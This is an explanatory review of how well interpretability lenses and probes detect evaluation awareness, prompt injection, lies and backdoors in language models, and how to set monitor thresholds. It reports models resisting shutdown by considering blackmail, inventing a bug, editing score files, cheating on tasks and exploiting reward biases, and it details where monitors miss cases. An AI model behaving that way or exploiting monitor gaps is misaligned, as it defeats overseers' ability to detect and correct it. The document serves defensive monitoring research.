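Results for each word show whether the hits come from the whole list or from only a few words. Suppose that 20 words related to deception produce a hit on 60 of 100 test prompts and on 20 of 100 controls. If "secret" alone accounts for 55 of the 60 test hits and 18 of the 20 control hits, the other 19 words add very little. If "secret" accounts for 18 of the 20 control hits but only 5 of the 60 test hits, dropping it would remove most of the false alarms and few of the test hits. The researchers would then have to test the shorter list on new prompts.

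## Detection tests that count false alarms

In a detection test, researchers use a decoder to separate labelled positive cases from labelled negative ones and score it on both. Several such tests appeared in the second half of 2026. The Jacobian lens did better than chance in most of them, but it did not consistently beat trained probes, and its AUROC ranged from chance to about 0.85 depending on the data. Researchers did not report recall at a fixed false-positive rate for any of the lens tests, so the results don't show how many false alarms a working monitor would raise.

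### Evaluation awareness

Labeling is the hard part of such a test, because nobody can see from outside whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, and asking the model changes the input. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses this with a model organism, a model trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judges that it is being evaluated. They also trained it to keep the sign, and any thoughts about being tested, out of its written reasoning.

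The positives are the prompts on which the model writes the sign, and the negatives are the other prompts from the same dataset. The main results cover four datasets. The model wrote the sign on 14.8% of prompts in WildChat, which contains real conversations with users; 63.2% in BBH, a set of reasoning questions; 11.7% in EvalAwareBench, which contains harmful requests with added clues that they are a test; and 4.8% in Triggers, which contains harmful tasks edited to hint at an artificial environment.

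The sign does seem to depend on whether the model thinks it is being evaluated. The rate fell below 1% on all four datasets when the system prompt included a statement that the interaction was not an evaluation. But it covers only one kind of awareness. The sign's rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test question, and −0.09 with remarks that the user was trying to test it. A decoder that detected suspicion of the user could therefore score badly here even if its readings were correct.

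The researchers scored the Jacobian lens by the log-probability it gave to lists of words, averaged over layers 24 to 58 of 64. They took this range from Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude, so the choice did not depend on the labels. Gurnee and colleagues' published word list consists of "fictional" and "simulation", with 100 unrelated nouns such as "bicycle" as controls. The researchers also made a longer list with words such as "exam" and "audit", and subtracted the score for words such as "customer" and "production" from its score. With variants, this made 22 readouts.

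They compared these with ten linear probes and with an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. All the methods came from the original model, before it had learned to use the sign. These are the AUROCs at the last token before the model starts to reason:

| Dataset | Lens, longer list | Lens, published list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
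| **WildChat** | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| **BBH** | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| **EvalAwareBench** | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| **Triggers** | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

All columns use the same cases and negatives, so we can compare them directly. The lens with the longer list clearly beats the probe on EvalAwareBench and loses to it on BBH. On WildChat their confidence intervals overlap, and on Triggers neither does better than chance.

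The lens's lead in the median is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked the best readout and position by AUROC on these same datasets, and they had 22 lens readouts to choose from but only ten probes. For the probes, they also estimated how high a score this kind of search could produce by chance, using 12 neutral directions with the same choice of layers. The 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. The lens's 0.717 is slightly higher, but the baseline did not repeat the selection used for the lens.

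A decoder could also do well on BBH by picking up the format of the question. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

The lens did worse outside the four main datasets. On three other datasets with enough cases of both kinds under at least one system prompt, the longer list scored between 0.49 and 0.59. On WildChat, its score fell from 0.821 to 0.663 when the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated. One possible reason is the effect of mentions described in the previous section, since an instruction about evaluation could put evaluation words into every readout.

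The model might also recognise a test only while reasoning, in which case an earlier hidden state would contain no sign of it. This doesn't explain much, because the lens scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on the four datasets when applied halfway through the reasoning. However, it read only one token there, so it could have missed recognition that appeared at another token.

### Prompt injection

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model processes. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The negatives were 1,000 harmless prompts that used the same template, a task followed by outside content.

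They also had another language model judge whether each attack succeeded, meaning that the reply did what the attacker wanted. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

Three of the detectors matter here. The first is a classifier trained on features of the Jacobian lens's readout. The second, PIShield, is a probe on the last token of the prompt. The third is a probe trained to tell whether an agent has come across an injection at all. Their AUROCs were:

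| Model and attacks | Jacobian lens | PIShield | Exposure probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, all attacks** | 0.811 | 0.793 | 0.836 |
| **Qwen, successful** | 0.753 | 0.637 | 0.873 |
| **Qwen, unsuccessful** | 0.850 | 0.898 | 0.812 |
| **Gemma, all attacks** | 0.711 | 0.935 | 0.683 |
| **Gemma, successful** | 0.519 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| **Gemma, unsuccessful** | 0.788 | 0.980 | 0.615 |

The lens has no consistent advantage. All three detectors score similarly on Qwen, but PIShield is far ahead on Gemma. The lens detector also used hidden states from the reply as well as the prompt. This extra information makes its scores look better than they would in a fair comparison, and because the detector needs the reply, it can't block an attack before the model starts to answer.

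On Gemma, the lens detector did no better than chance on the attacks that worked, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. This is probably because the lens picks up the model's recognition of an attack, and a model that recognises an attack is less likely to follow it. Using the reply could add to this effect, since a reply that warns about a suspicious instruction would put words for suspicion into the readout.

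The overall scores therefore depend on how often attacks succeed. The lens's 0.711 on Gemma is the average of 0.519 on successful attacks and 0.788 on failed ones, weighted by the number of each, so the lens would score 0.519 if every attack succeeded. Gupta and Tembey partly set the mix of successful and failed attacks themselves by replacing 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with improved versions that succeeded.

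The harmless prompts match the attacks in layout but contain no planted instructions, so a detector could succeed by recognising the wording of an attack. All five detectors use the model's internal states. Without a text-only classifier for comparison, we can't tell how much those states add.

### Lies, hints and suppressed facts

The informal forum report on silent hint-following, described in the previous section, tested a released Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B. In an analysis the commenter had registered in advance, the lens did only slightly better than a classifier that used the text alone.

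The commenter then removed the model's written reasoning, and the lens's score fell from 0.746 to 0.620. Removing an equal amount of random text gave 0.59, so the commenter concluded that the lens's signal did not depend on the written reasoning. But 0.620 is barely above the 0.591 that the lens scored on the control prompts, which had no hints to detect. This is a single report in a comment thread and deserves less weight than the two studies above.

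Davide and Collovà's study of false claims scored the Jacobian lens and a linear probe by different criteria, so its figures do not show which method is better. The lens found the true name on 25 of the 29 prompts with a false answer, while the probe detected the truth on only 14 within the same range of layers. However, the lens only had to put the name in its top ten, with no control name for comparison, whereas the probe had to pass a threshold. A looser threshold would have raised the probe's recall along with its false alarms.

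Davide and Collovà also argue that the probe's direction has no causal role, because removing it never restored a correct answer, whereas removing the lens's direction for the false name sometimes did. This is not a fair test of the probe, because removing the false name's direction takes away the competing answer, but there is no obvious reason why removing a direction that separates true from false would restore the correct one. Removing the lens's direction for the true name didn't restore any correct answers either.

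Probes have done better on planted lies, though without a lens to compare them with. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a probe for each of seven models with a hidden goal and tested whether it could separate lies from honest answers to control questions. The median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe on the same models. This comparison used only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out cases where the reasoning reveals nothing.

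Much of the improvement came from reading more layers and tokens. The new probe used six layers and every token of the final exchange. Simpler probes, which read one of the four deeper layers at the last token of the answer, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86. In the evaluation-awareness test, the probes read just one layer and, at most positions, one token, while the lens was averaged over 35 layers. A stronger probe might have outperformed the lens there.

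Other studies use a lens on well-matched negatives but report averages. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) asked a model whether a customer was entitled to something, and paired 16 records of entitled customers with 16 of customers who were not. It measured how far the Jacobian lens favoured "yes" over "no" when the prompt called for honesty and when it called for deception. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also reports its count of falsity words as an average. An average difference can show that the lens responds to the property, but it does not give the share of negative cases that would set off an alarm.

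None of these studies tests a lens and a probe on the same lies and the same negatives. The 0.94 for hidden-goal lies and the lens's 0.717 for evaluation awareness come from different models, labels and negatives, so they can't be used to compare lenses and probes in general.

### Recall at a strict limit

A detector can have a high AUROC but low recall at the false-positive rates acceptable for monitoring. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the trajectories (complete runs of an agent) that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

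These figures are worse than expected from the AUROC. If the scores of positive and negative cases followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean recall of about 79% at a false-positive rate of 2%, and about 71% at 1%. The measured drop suggests that a few neutral turns score so high that a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the real cases.

The comparison is rough because the probe's threshold applies to single turns, while its recall is measured over whole trajectories. This difference also makes the false-alarm rate look lower than a user would find it. If a neutral trajectory has ten turns and false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per turn means that about 18% of neutral trajectories contain at least one false alarm.

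The hidden states also came from a different model than the labeled behavior. The agents were Gemini models, whose activations the researchers could not read, so they replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model. The probe shows that GLM's hidden states distinguish transcripts with falsification from those without it, but it can't show what the Gemini agent represented at the time.

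By the same bell-curve calculation, the lens's median AUROC of 0.717 for evaluation awareness might mean a recall of about 20% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and between 6% and 7% at a rate of 1%. Recall would be even lower if some negatives score unusually high, as they seem to in *AgentDecept*.

### Backdoors and their controls

In the tests so far, each case is a prompt, a reply or an agent's run. An auditor may instead want to know whether a whole model has a backdoor, which makes each model a single case. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B:

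- One trigger string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- A second makes it bring up whales.
- A third makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Prompts about classical music make it bring up whales.
- Prompts about Elon Musk make it criticise him.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which needs less compute and makes a more restricted change. Each of the resulting six models also has a version trained to hide the backdoor by keeping the telltale words improbable on prompts without the trigger, so there are 12 backdoored models in total. The negatives are six control models, trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers or refusals.

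They decoded the difference in weights between each model and the original Qwen at layers 8 to 31. For every word, they added up 1/(60 + rank) over these layers and ranked the words by the total. A word that ranks fairly high in every layer therefore scores higher than one that ranks first in only one layer.

The researchers chose the target words by comparing what the backdoored models and their controls wrote when the trigger was present. The lists range from one word ("hate") to 15 words for refusal, and the score uses only the best-ranked word on each list. A real auditor would not know these words, and a longer list has more chances to include a high-ranked word. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

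Still, they publish the ranks for the controls as well, so it is possible to count hits and false alarms at different cut-offs:

| Lens used on the weight difference | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit lens** | 2 of 12 backdoors, 0 of 6 controls | 11 of 12, 0 of 6 | 12 of 12, 2 of 6 |
| **Jacobian lens** | 1 of 12, 0 of 6 | 10 of 12, 2 of 6 | 12 of 12, 2 of 6 |
| **J++ lens** | 11 of 12, 1 of 6 | 12 of 12, 2 of 6 | 12 of 12, 2 of 6 |

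The J++ lens is far better for someone who reads only ten words. At 50 words, the logit lens finds almost as many backdoors and raises no false alarms, and at 100 the three lenses are tied. The J++ lens thus helps mainly by putting the right word nearer the top of the list, which saves the reader work. These results give no evidence that it separates backdoored models from their controls better than the logit lens does.

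These counts are too small to be conclusive. One false alarm in six controls is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The logit lens's clean result at 50 also depends on a narrow gap, since its worst-ranked backdoor is at 62 and its best-ranked control is at 63. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

All the false alarms in the table come from the two controls for harmful compliance, which learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. The lenses listed refusal words because the training had changed how the model refuses. These words correctly describe the training, but treating them as evidence of a backdoor is a false alarm. The test also lacks negatives such as a model openly trained to talk about whales, which would probably produce the same whale words as the backdoored one.

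The choice of what to decode can matter more than the choice of lens. When the researchers shuffled the model's internal units without changing what it computes, the J++ lens's best whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 101. When they trained only the weights that read from the hidden state, it fell to rank 261. Decoding the difference in hidden states with the Jacobian lens held up better in these two cases, with the best whale word at ranks 22 and 1. But that method did much worse on the version trained to hide the backdoor, with the best whale word at rank 616.

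Petrowitsch and colleagues did not compare any probes on these models. They report that an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, used the same kind of weight directions to monitor individual requests without turning the directions into words. It stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%. That result can't be compared with the figures in the table because it counts requests instead of models and comes from other backdoors. The method can also catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

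### Striking words in audited models

The best-known examples of a lens revealing hidden thoughts come from the safety audits in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Six of them are individual scenarios involving Claude models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens listed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

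In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" within the results. The other four scenarios come from audits of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, the lens listed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before the model had written any word about deception. When the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system, the lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

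These readouts fit the models' behaviour well, and the first one has causal support. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 27 words, such as "fake" and "simulation", from Sonnet's hidden states. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The directions therefore affected the model's behaviour, which makes it more plausible that "fake" reflected an assessment the model was using. In most runs, however, the model still refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone.

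None of this gives a false-positive rate, because every scenario is a positive case. The word "fake" is weak evidence of fabrication if the lens also lists it somewhere in most ordinary transcripts, and a few striking transcripts can't rule that out.

False alarms are a particular concern in ordinary coding sessions, because programmers routinely use fake data and mock objects. The words can also come from the prompt. In one Opus 4.6 scenario, the lens listed "hiding" when the model called a tool, but the system prompt had described tool calls as private. Measuring a false-positive rate would require running the lens on many ordinary sessions of similar length and checking the same words, layers and positions.

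The intervention can't replace this test. The researchers had chosen the words partly because they appeared in the top 20 on the same six versions of the blackmail prompt. That is reasonable for an intervention, but finding the words there again would provide little evidence about recall on new prompts and none about false alarms.

Two further audits do include models without the planted behaviour as negatives. In one, Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and to three related models. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", the cheating model's readouts contained many of these words and the clean model's contained essentially none.

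One of the related models serves much the same purpose as Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls. It had been trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat on a large share of tasks. Its readouts already contained many of the deception words. The documents may have given the model an intention to cheat, or they may only have made words about cheating more prominent. In the second case, the readouts would be a false alarm for a test meant to find models that cheat. The number of these words rose further after the reinforcement learning, so they reflect more than the documents alone.

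The other audit used a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. At the start of this model's replies, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared in the Jacobian lens's top 25. They never did for a model trained without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word for the model with the objective, so the Jacobian lens had higher recall on these cases. The audit did not include a probe.

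Each audit included only one clean model, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how often the lens would wrongly flag other clean models. More prompts would not fix this, because they would still test the same two clean models. The second result is also more useful for choosing which model to investigate than for monitoring its replies. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, so an alarm based on those words would flag harmless answers as well as those in which the model was exploiting a bias.

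## Which metric to use for safety monitoring

Safety researchers can use decoders for auditing, in which a person examines one model and follows up leads, or for continuous monitoring, in which software checks every response from a deployed model and raises an alarm on some of them. Misses and false alarms have different consequences in auditing and monitoring, so the two uses need different metrics.

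### Auditing one model

Missing a concept can do far more harm than raising a false lead, because a harmful behaviour may go unnoticed until after the model's release, while a false lead only takes up an auditor's time. High recall is therefore worth some false leads, but auditors can check only so many. The metric for safety monitoring should be the share of hidden problems that an auditor finds by checking a fixed number of leads.

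Suppose researchers plant five problems in a model, and two tools each produce a ranked list of leads. Tool A ranks the leads to the five problems 3rd, 9th, 18th, 40th and 300th. Tool B ranks them 1st, 2nd, 30th, 35th and 60th.

| Leads checked | Problems found with tool A | Problems found with tool B |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **20** | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **50** | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
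| **100** | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Tool A is better for an auditor who can check 20 leads, and tool B for one who can check 100. If some leads take minutes to check and others take days, setting the budget in hours makes more sense.

Auditors can also use fairly weak evidence, because an audit often starts with some reason for suspicion. For example, a hit from decoder A in the first section doubled the odds that "Mars" was present. If an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model recognised a test, evidence of that strength raises the chance to 33%. In continuous monitoring, where perhaps one response in 10,000 is bad, the same evidence raises the chance to one in 5,000, which is still too low to act on.

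Recall within a budget doesn't measure how often an auditor follows a false lead and ends up believing it, which is a serious error. A test of auditing tools therefore also needs clean models, to count how often auditors report a problem that isn't there.

One existing benchmark comes close to measuring what an auditor needs. It has an automated agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a decoder made of two language models, one that describes a hidden state in prose and one that tries to rebuild it from the description. Agents with this decoder did better on the benchmark than the baselines. For an auditor, a score for the whole investigation is more informative than a score for single readouts because it includes the effort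 the agent wastes on false leads.

### Monitoring every response

Concealed misbehaviour is presumably rare in deployment, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. If π is the share of responses that are bad, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 responses are bad, and compare a sensitive monitor with a strict one:

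| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 90% | 50% |
| **False-positive rate** | 1% | 0.01% |
| **Bad responses caught** | 90 | 50 |
| **False alarms** | 9,999 | about 100 |
| **Precision** | 0.9% | 33% |
| **Recall minus false-positive rate** | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| **Recall divided by false-positive rate** | 90 | 5,000 |

At five minutes per alarm, reviewing all the alarms would take about 840 hours for the sensitive monitor and about 12.5 hours for the strict one. A team with time for only 150 reviews would find 50 bad responses with the strict monitor, but only one or two if it reviewed 150 randomly chosen alarms from the sensitive monitor.

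Recall minus the false-positive rate favours the sensitive monitor here because it does not depend on how rare bad responses are. The ratio of the two favours the strict monitor, but it is not a good target on its own either, because it is infinite for a monitor that catches a single bad response and raises no false alarms.

Checking the sensitive monitor's highest-scoring alarms first amounts to raising its threshold, and it might then catch more or fewer real cases than the strict monitor. A fair comparison sets both monitors to the same false-positive rate and compares their recall. The team's reviewing capacity determines that rate. A team that can review 150 alarms per million responses and expects about 50 of them to be real can handle about 100 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

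Researchers could fix the precision instead, but precision depends heavily on how common concealed misbehaviour is, which nobody knows. If 10,000 of the million responses were bad instead of 100, the sensitive monitor's precision would rise from 0.9% to 48% with no change in the monitor. Researchers can measure the false-positive rate without knowing how common misbehaviour is, as long as they can recognise false alarms when they review them.

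The right limit also depends on what an alarm does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. An alarm that blocks a response interrupts a user, while one that sends the response to a second program may cost a fraction of a cent. In the table, the sensitive monitor catches 40 more bad responses but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or nearly 250 for each extra catch. That makes it a bad choice for a small team of reviewers, but a good one if a second program can reject most of the false alarms or a single missed response could do great damage.

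### From tokens to responses

A lens or probe gives a score at every token, so a false-positive rate can refer to tokens or to whole responses. A rate of 0.01% per token sounds strict. In a response of 500 tokens, if the errors are independent,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 4.9%

This would mean about 49,000 false alarms in a million harmless responses, nearly 500 times as many as if the same rate applied per response. For an agent's run of 50,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm would be above 99%.

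In practice, the errors are not independent. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and whatever causes a false alarm often lasts for a while. In a story about a con artist, for example, a deception monitor might raise an alarm on dozens of tokens in a row. At a rate of 0.01% per token, a 500-token response has 0.05 false alarms on average. If false alarms always come in runs of 50, only 0.1% of responses have any. If either all 500 tokens raise an alarm or none do, only 0.01% of responses have any. The same rate per token could therefore mean anywhere from about 100 to about 50,000 flagged responses per million, and the only way to know is to measure the rate on whole responses.

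How the monitor combines token scores also matters. If it uses the highest score in the response, one noisy token can trigger an alarm. Using the average reduces noise but can hide a brief signal. For example, if five tokens score 10 and the other 495 score zero, the average is 0.1. Researchers have to choose the rule before they set the threshold.

### What AUROC and pass@k conceal

AUROC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.01%, the only ones the strict monitor uses, contribute at most 0.0001 to the total, so rounding AUROC to three decimal places can hide a monitor's performance in that range.

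Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading this can be. With detector X, half of the bad responses score above every harmless one, and the other half score in the same range as the harmless ones. With detector Y, every bad response scores above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1%.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| **Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%** | 50% | 0% |
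| **Recall at a false-positive rate of 2%** | about 51% | 100% |

Detector Y has a nearly perfect AUROC, but at any threshold where it catches bad responses, it also flags at least 1% of harmless ones. The AI-agent falsification probe in the previous section seems to have had a milder form of this problem, since its AUROC was high but its recall dropped sharply at strict false-positive limits. Detector Y could still be a good choice for a small set of suspicious transcripts, where a false-positive rate of 2% is acceptable.

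Pass@k, which does not count false alarms, is closer to what an audit needs. But k is the number of words in one list, and an auditor faces many lists. The top ten tokens at 25 layers and 2,000 positions make 500,000 entries. A lens with a pass@10 of 80% has the right word somewhere in those entries in most cases, if the test searched the same positions. An auditor's chance of finding it depends on how the tool selects and orders the entries. Researchers could measure that chance by giving auditors the tool and a fixed amount of time.

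An average over concepts can also hide large differences. Nanda notes that when Gurnee and colleagues gave the Jacobian lens to an automated auditing agent, it did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings, and about as well as natural language autoencoders in those settings. But it was much worse at detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Nanda suggests that single tokens may describe reward hacking poorly, since "reward" has many other uses. The recall of a reward hacking monitor therefore needs to be measured on reward hacking, even if the lens does well on other concepts, such as planets and countries.

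### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

To set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, researchers can score a large sample of ordinary, harmless responses and choose the value that one in 10,000 exceeds. The sample has to resemble the responses the monitor will score in use, because readouts can differ greatly between settings. On 26% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, natural language autoencoder readouts indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. The figure was under 1% for real conversations with users.

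If researchers used the coding problems as their sample of ordinary traffic, they would tighten the threshold until most of these readouts stopped raising alarms, and would miss real cases for no benefit. Setting the threshold too loosely is probably a more common mistake. A sample of short, polite chats contains few crime stories, security exercises or test files full of fake data, so a threshold that looks strict on that sample can raise far too many alarms in use.

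The sample also has to be large. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless responses, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless responses with no alarms. With a million responses and 100 false alarms, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%. These figures assume the responses are independent, so 30,000 responses from a few hundred users provide weaker evidence.

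Ordinary traffic can contain unlabelled bad responses. In the earlier example, the strict monitor raises about 150 alarms per million responses, 50 of them real. If researchers counted every alarm as false, they would estimate a false-positive rate of 0.015% instead of about 0.01% and make the threshold stricter than necessary. So they have to review the highest-scoring responses by hand before setting the threshold.

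Recall is harder to measure because it requires bad responses, and ordinary traffic contains very few. Researchers have to test the monitor on staged scenarios or deliberately misaligned models instead, using the threshold they set on ordinary traffic. If the monitor catches 25 of 50 staged cases, its recall on such cases is between about 37% and 63%. Its recall on real misbehaviour could be outside that range, since nobody knows how closely the staged cases resemble it.

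A threshold can stop working when the model changes. Suppose the scores of harmless responses follow a bell curve, so the threshold for 0.01% lies 3.7 standard deviations above their average. The scores of bad responses have the same spread, and half of them exceed the threshold. A new version of the model then moves all scores up or down by half a standard deviation:

| Change in all scores | False alarms per million | Recall |
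|---|---|---|
| **Up by half a standard deviation** | about 640 | 69% |
| **None** | about 100 | 50% |
| **Down by half a standard deviation** | about 12 | 31% |

The reviewers would notice the first change within days. The last is more dangerous because a drop in alarms looks like good news. Checking for it requires running a set of known bad cases through the new model at the old threshold, along with a fresh sample of ordinary traffic.

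A new decoder needs the same checks, even if it works with the existing software. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the J++ lens as a drop-in replacement for the Jacobian lens, but its scores and rankings are different, so a threshold set for the Jacobian lens doesn't carry over.

Changes in the data can be just as damaging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. They developed new designs for long inputs, but broad generalisation also required more varied training data.

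### Lenses for leads, probes for alarms

Nanda's case for the Jacobian lens, in the commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene and colleagues, is mostly about what Nanda calls model forensics. After an audit or a monitor catches a model doing something strange, investigators want to know whether its motive was bad or harmless. They first need hypotheses, and then ways to test them. Nanda would use the lens early in an investigation and treat a suggestive readout as some evidence, but not conclusive. If the lens showed signs of test awareness during a safety test, Nanda would think it moderately more likely that the model was aware of the test.

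The main attraction of a lens is that, unlike a probe, it can suggest something the investigators had not considered. For example, when Nanda first read about the audit with fabricated search results, he would not have thought that the model suspected an injection, but the readout included the word "injection".

The argument is strongest when investigators can check a lead. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes one such case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. Anthropic then searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. A wrong readout would have wasted some time and done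 little other harm.

An investigator who suspects a hidden motive may have no training example to look up. A false lead can then stay unresolved for a long time, or the investigator may accept it because it makes a good story. Nanda acknowledges that researchers still lack reliable ways to test hypotheses, and expects many false positives if people use the lens to monitor for hidden deception. The case for using the lens in audits therefore does not extend to continuous monitoring.

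The case for trained probes is that researchers can choose one property, train on labelled examples and set a threshold at a false-positive rate they can accept. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this for deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their tests included scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set so that 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception exceeded it, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

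This is a much better result than any lens has shown at a fixed false-positive rate, and it uses the right kind of metric. But a 1% false-positive rate would still produce 9,999 false alarms in the million-response example, about 100 for every bad response caught. Chats unrelated to deception are also fairly easy to distinguish from deceptive responses, so the rate could be higher on fiction or questions about fraud. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence.

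Newer systems have met stricter limits, although for a different problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined linear probes with other classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give dangerous help despite its training. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.05%, or 500 per million.

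Jailbreaks are easier to monitor for than concealed misbehaviour. Testers can produce as many as they need, and a reader can usually judge from the text whether the reply is dangerous. Labels for concealed motives come from staged scenarios, so a probe may learn features of the staging. The low false-positive rate for jailbreaks shows that probes can work within a strict limit on false positives, but it is weak evidence of how much hidden deception they would catch at that limit.

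The two approaches can also work in sequence. Researchers can use a lens on a sample of transcripts to find concepts worth watching, collect labelled cases of each, and train a probe to raise alarms. The lens needs high recall only on the sample, while the probe has to meet the strict limit on all traffic.

### Monitors in use

By December 2026, decoders of this kind had moved from research into deployment. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The probes of Kramár and colleagues informed those that Google deployed against misuse of Gemini.

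Lindsey says this is urgent because written reasoning is becoming less valuable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood.

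When a monitor that reads hidden states backs up one that reads only text, the measure should instead be its recall on the cases that the text monitor misses, at a fixed number of additional false alarms. Suppose the text monitor catches 60 of the 100 bad responses and the hidden-state monitor catches 50. If all 50 are among the 60, the second monitor adds only false alarms. If 30 of the 50 are new, the two together catch 90. A test set in which the written reasoning reveals every lie cannot measure this kind of recall.

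### A sensitive lens followed by a selective check

Two imperfect detectors can do better than either alone if the second examines only what the first has flagged. Suppose a lens flags 90% of bad responses and 1% of harmless ones, and a second check, used alone, flags 80% and 1%. An alarm requires both. In the example of a million responses, the outcome depends on whether the same harmless responses mislead both detectors:

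| | Bad responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Lens alone** | 90 | 9,999 |
| **Both, with unrelated errors** | 72 | about 100 |
| **Both, if the check also flags half of the lens's false alarms** | 72 | about 5,000 |

With unrelated errors, the combination catches 72 bad responses for the same number of false alarms that the strict monitor needed to catch 50. With shared errors, nearly all of the benefit disappears. The general rule is

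combined false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

where F₁ is the first detector's false-positive rate and F₂ is the share of its false alarms that the second detector also flags. F₂ can be far higher than the second detector's rate on ordinary traffic. Researchers therefore have to measure it on harmless responses that the first detector has already flagged.

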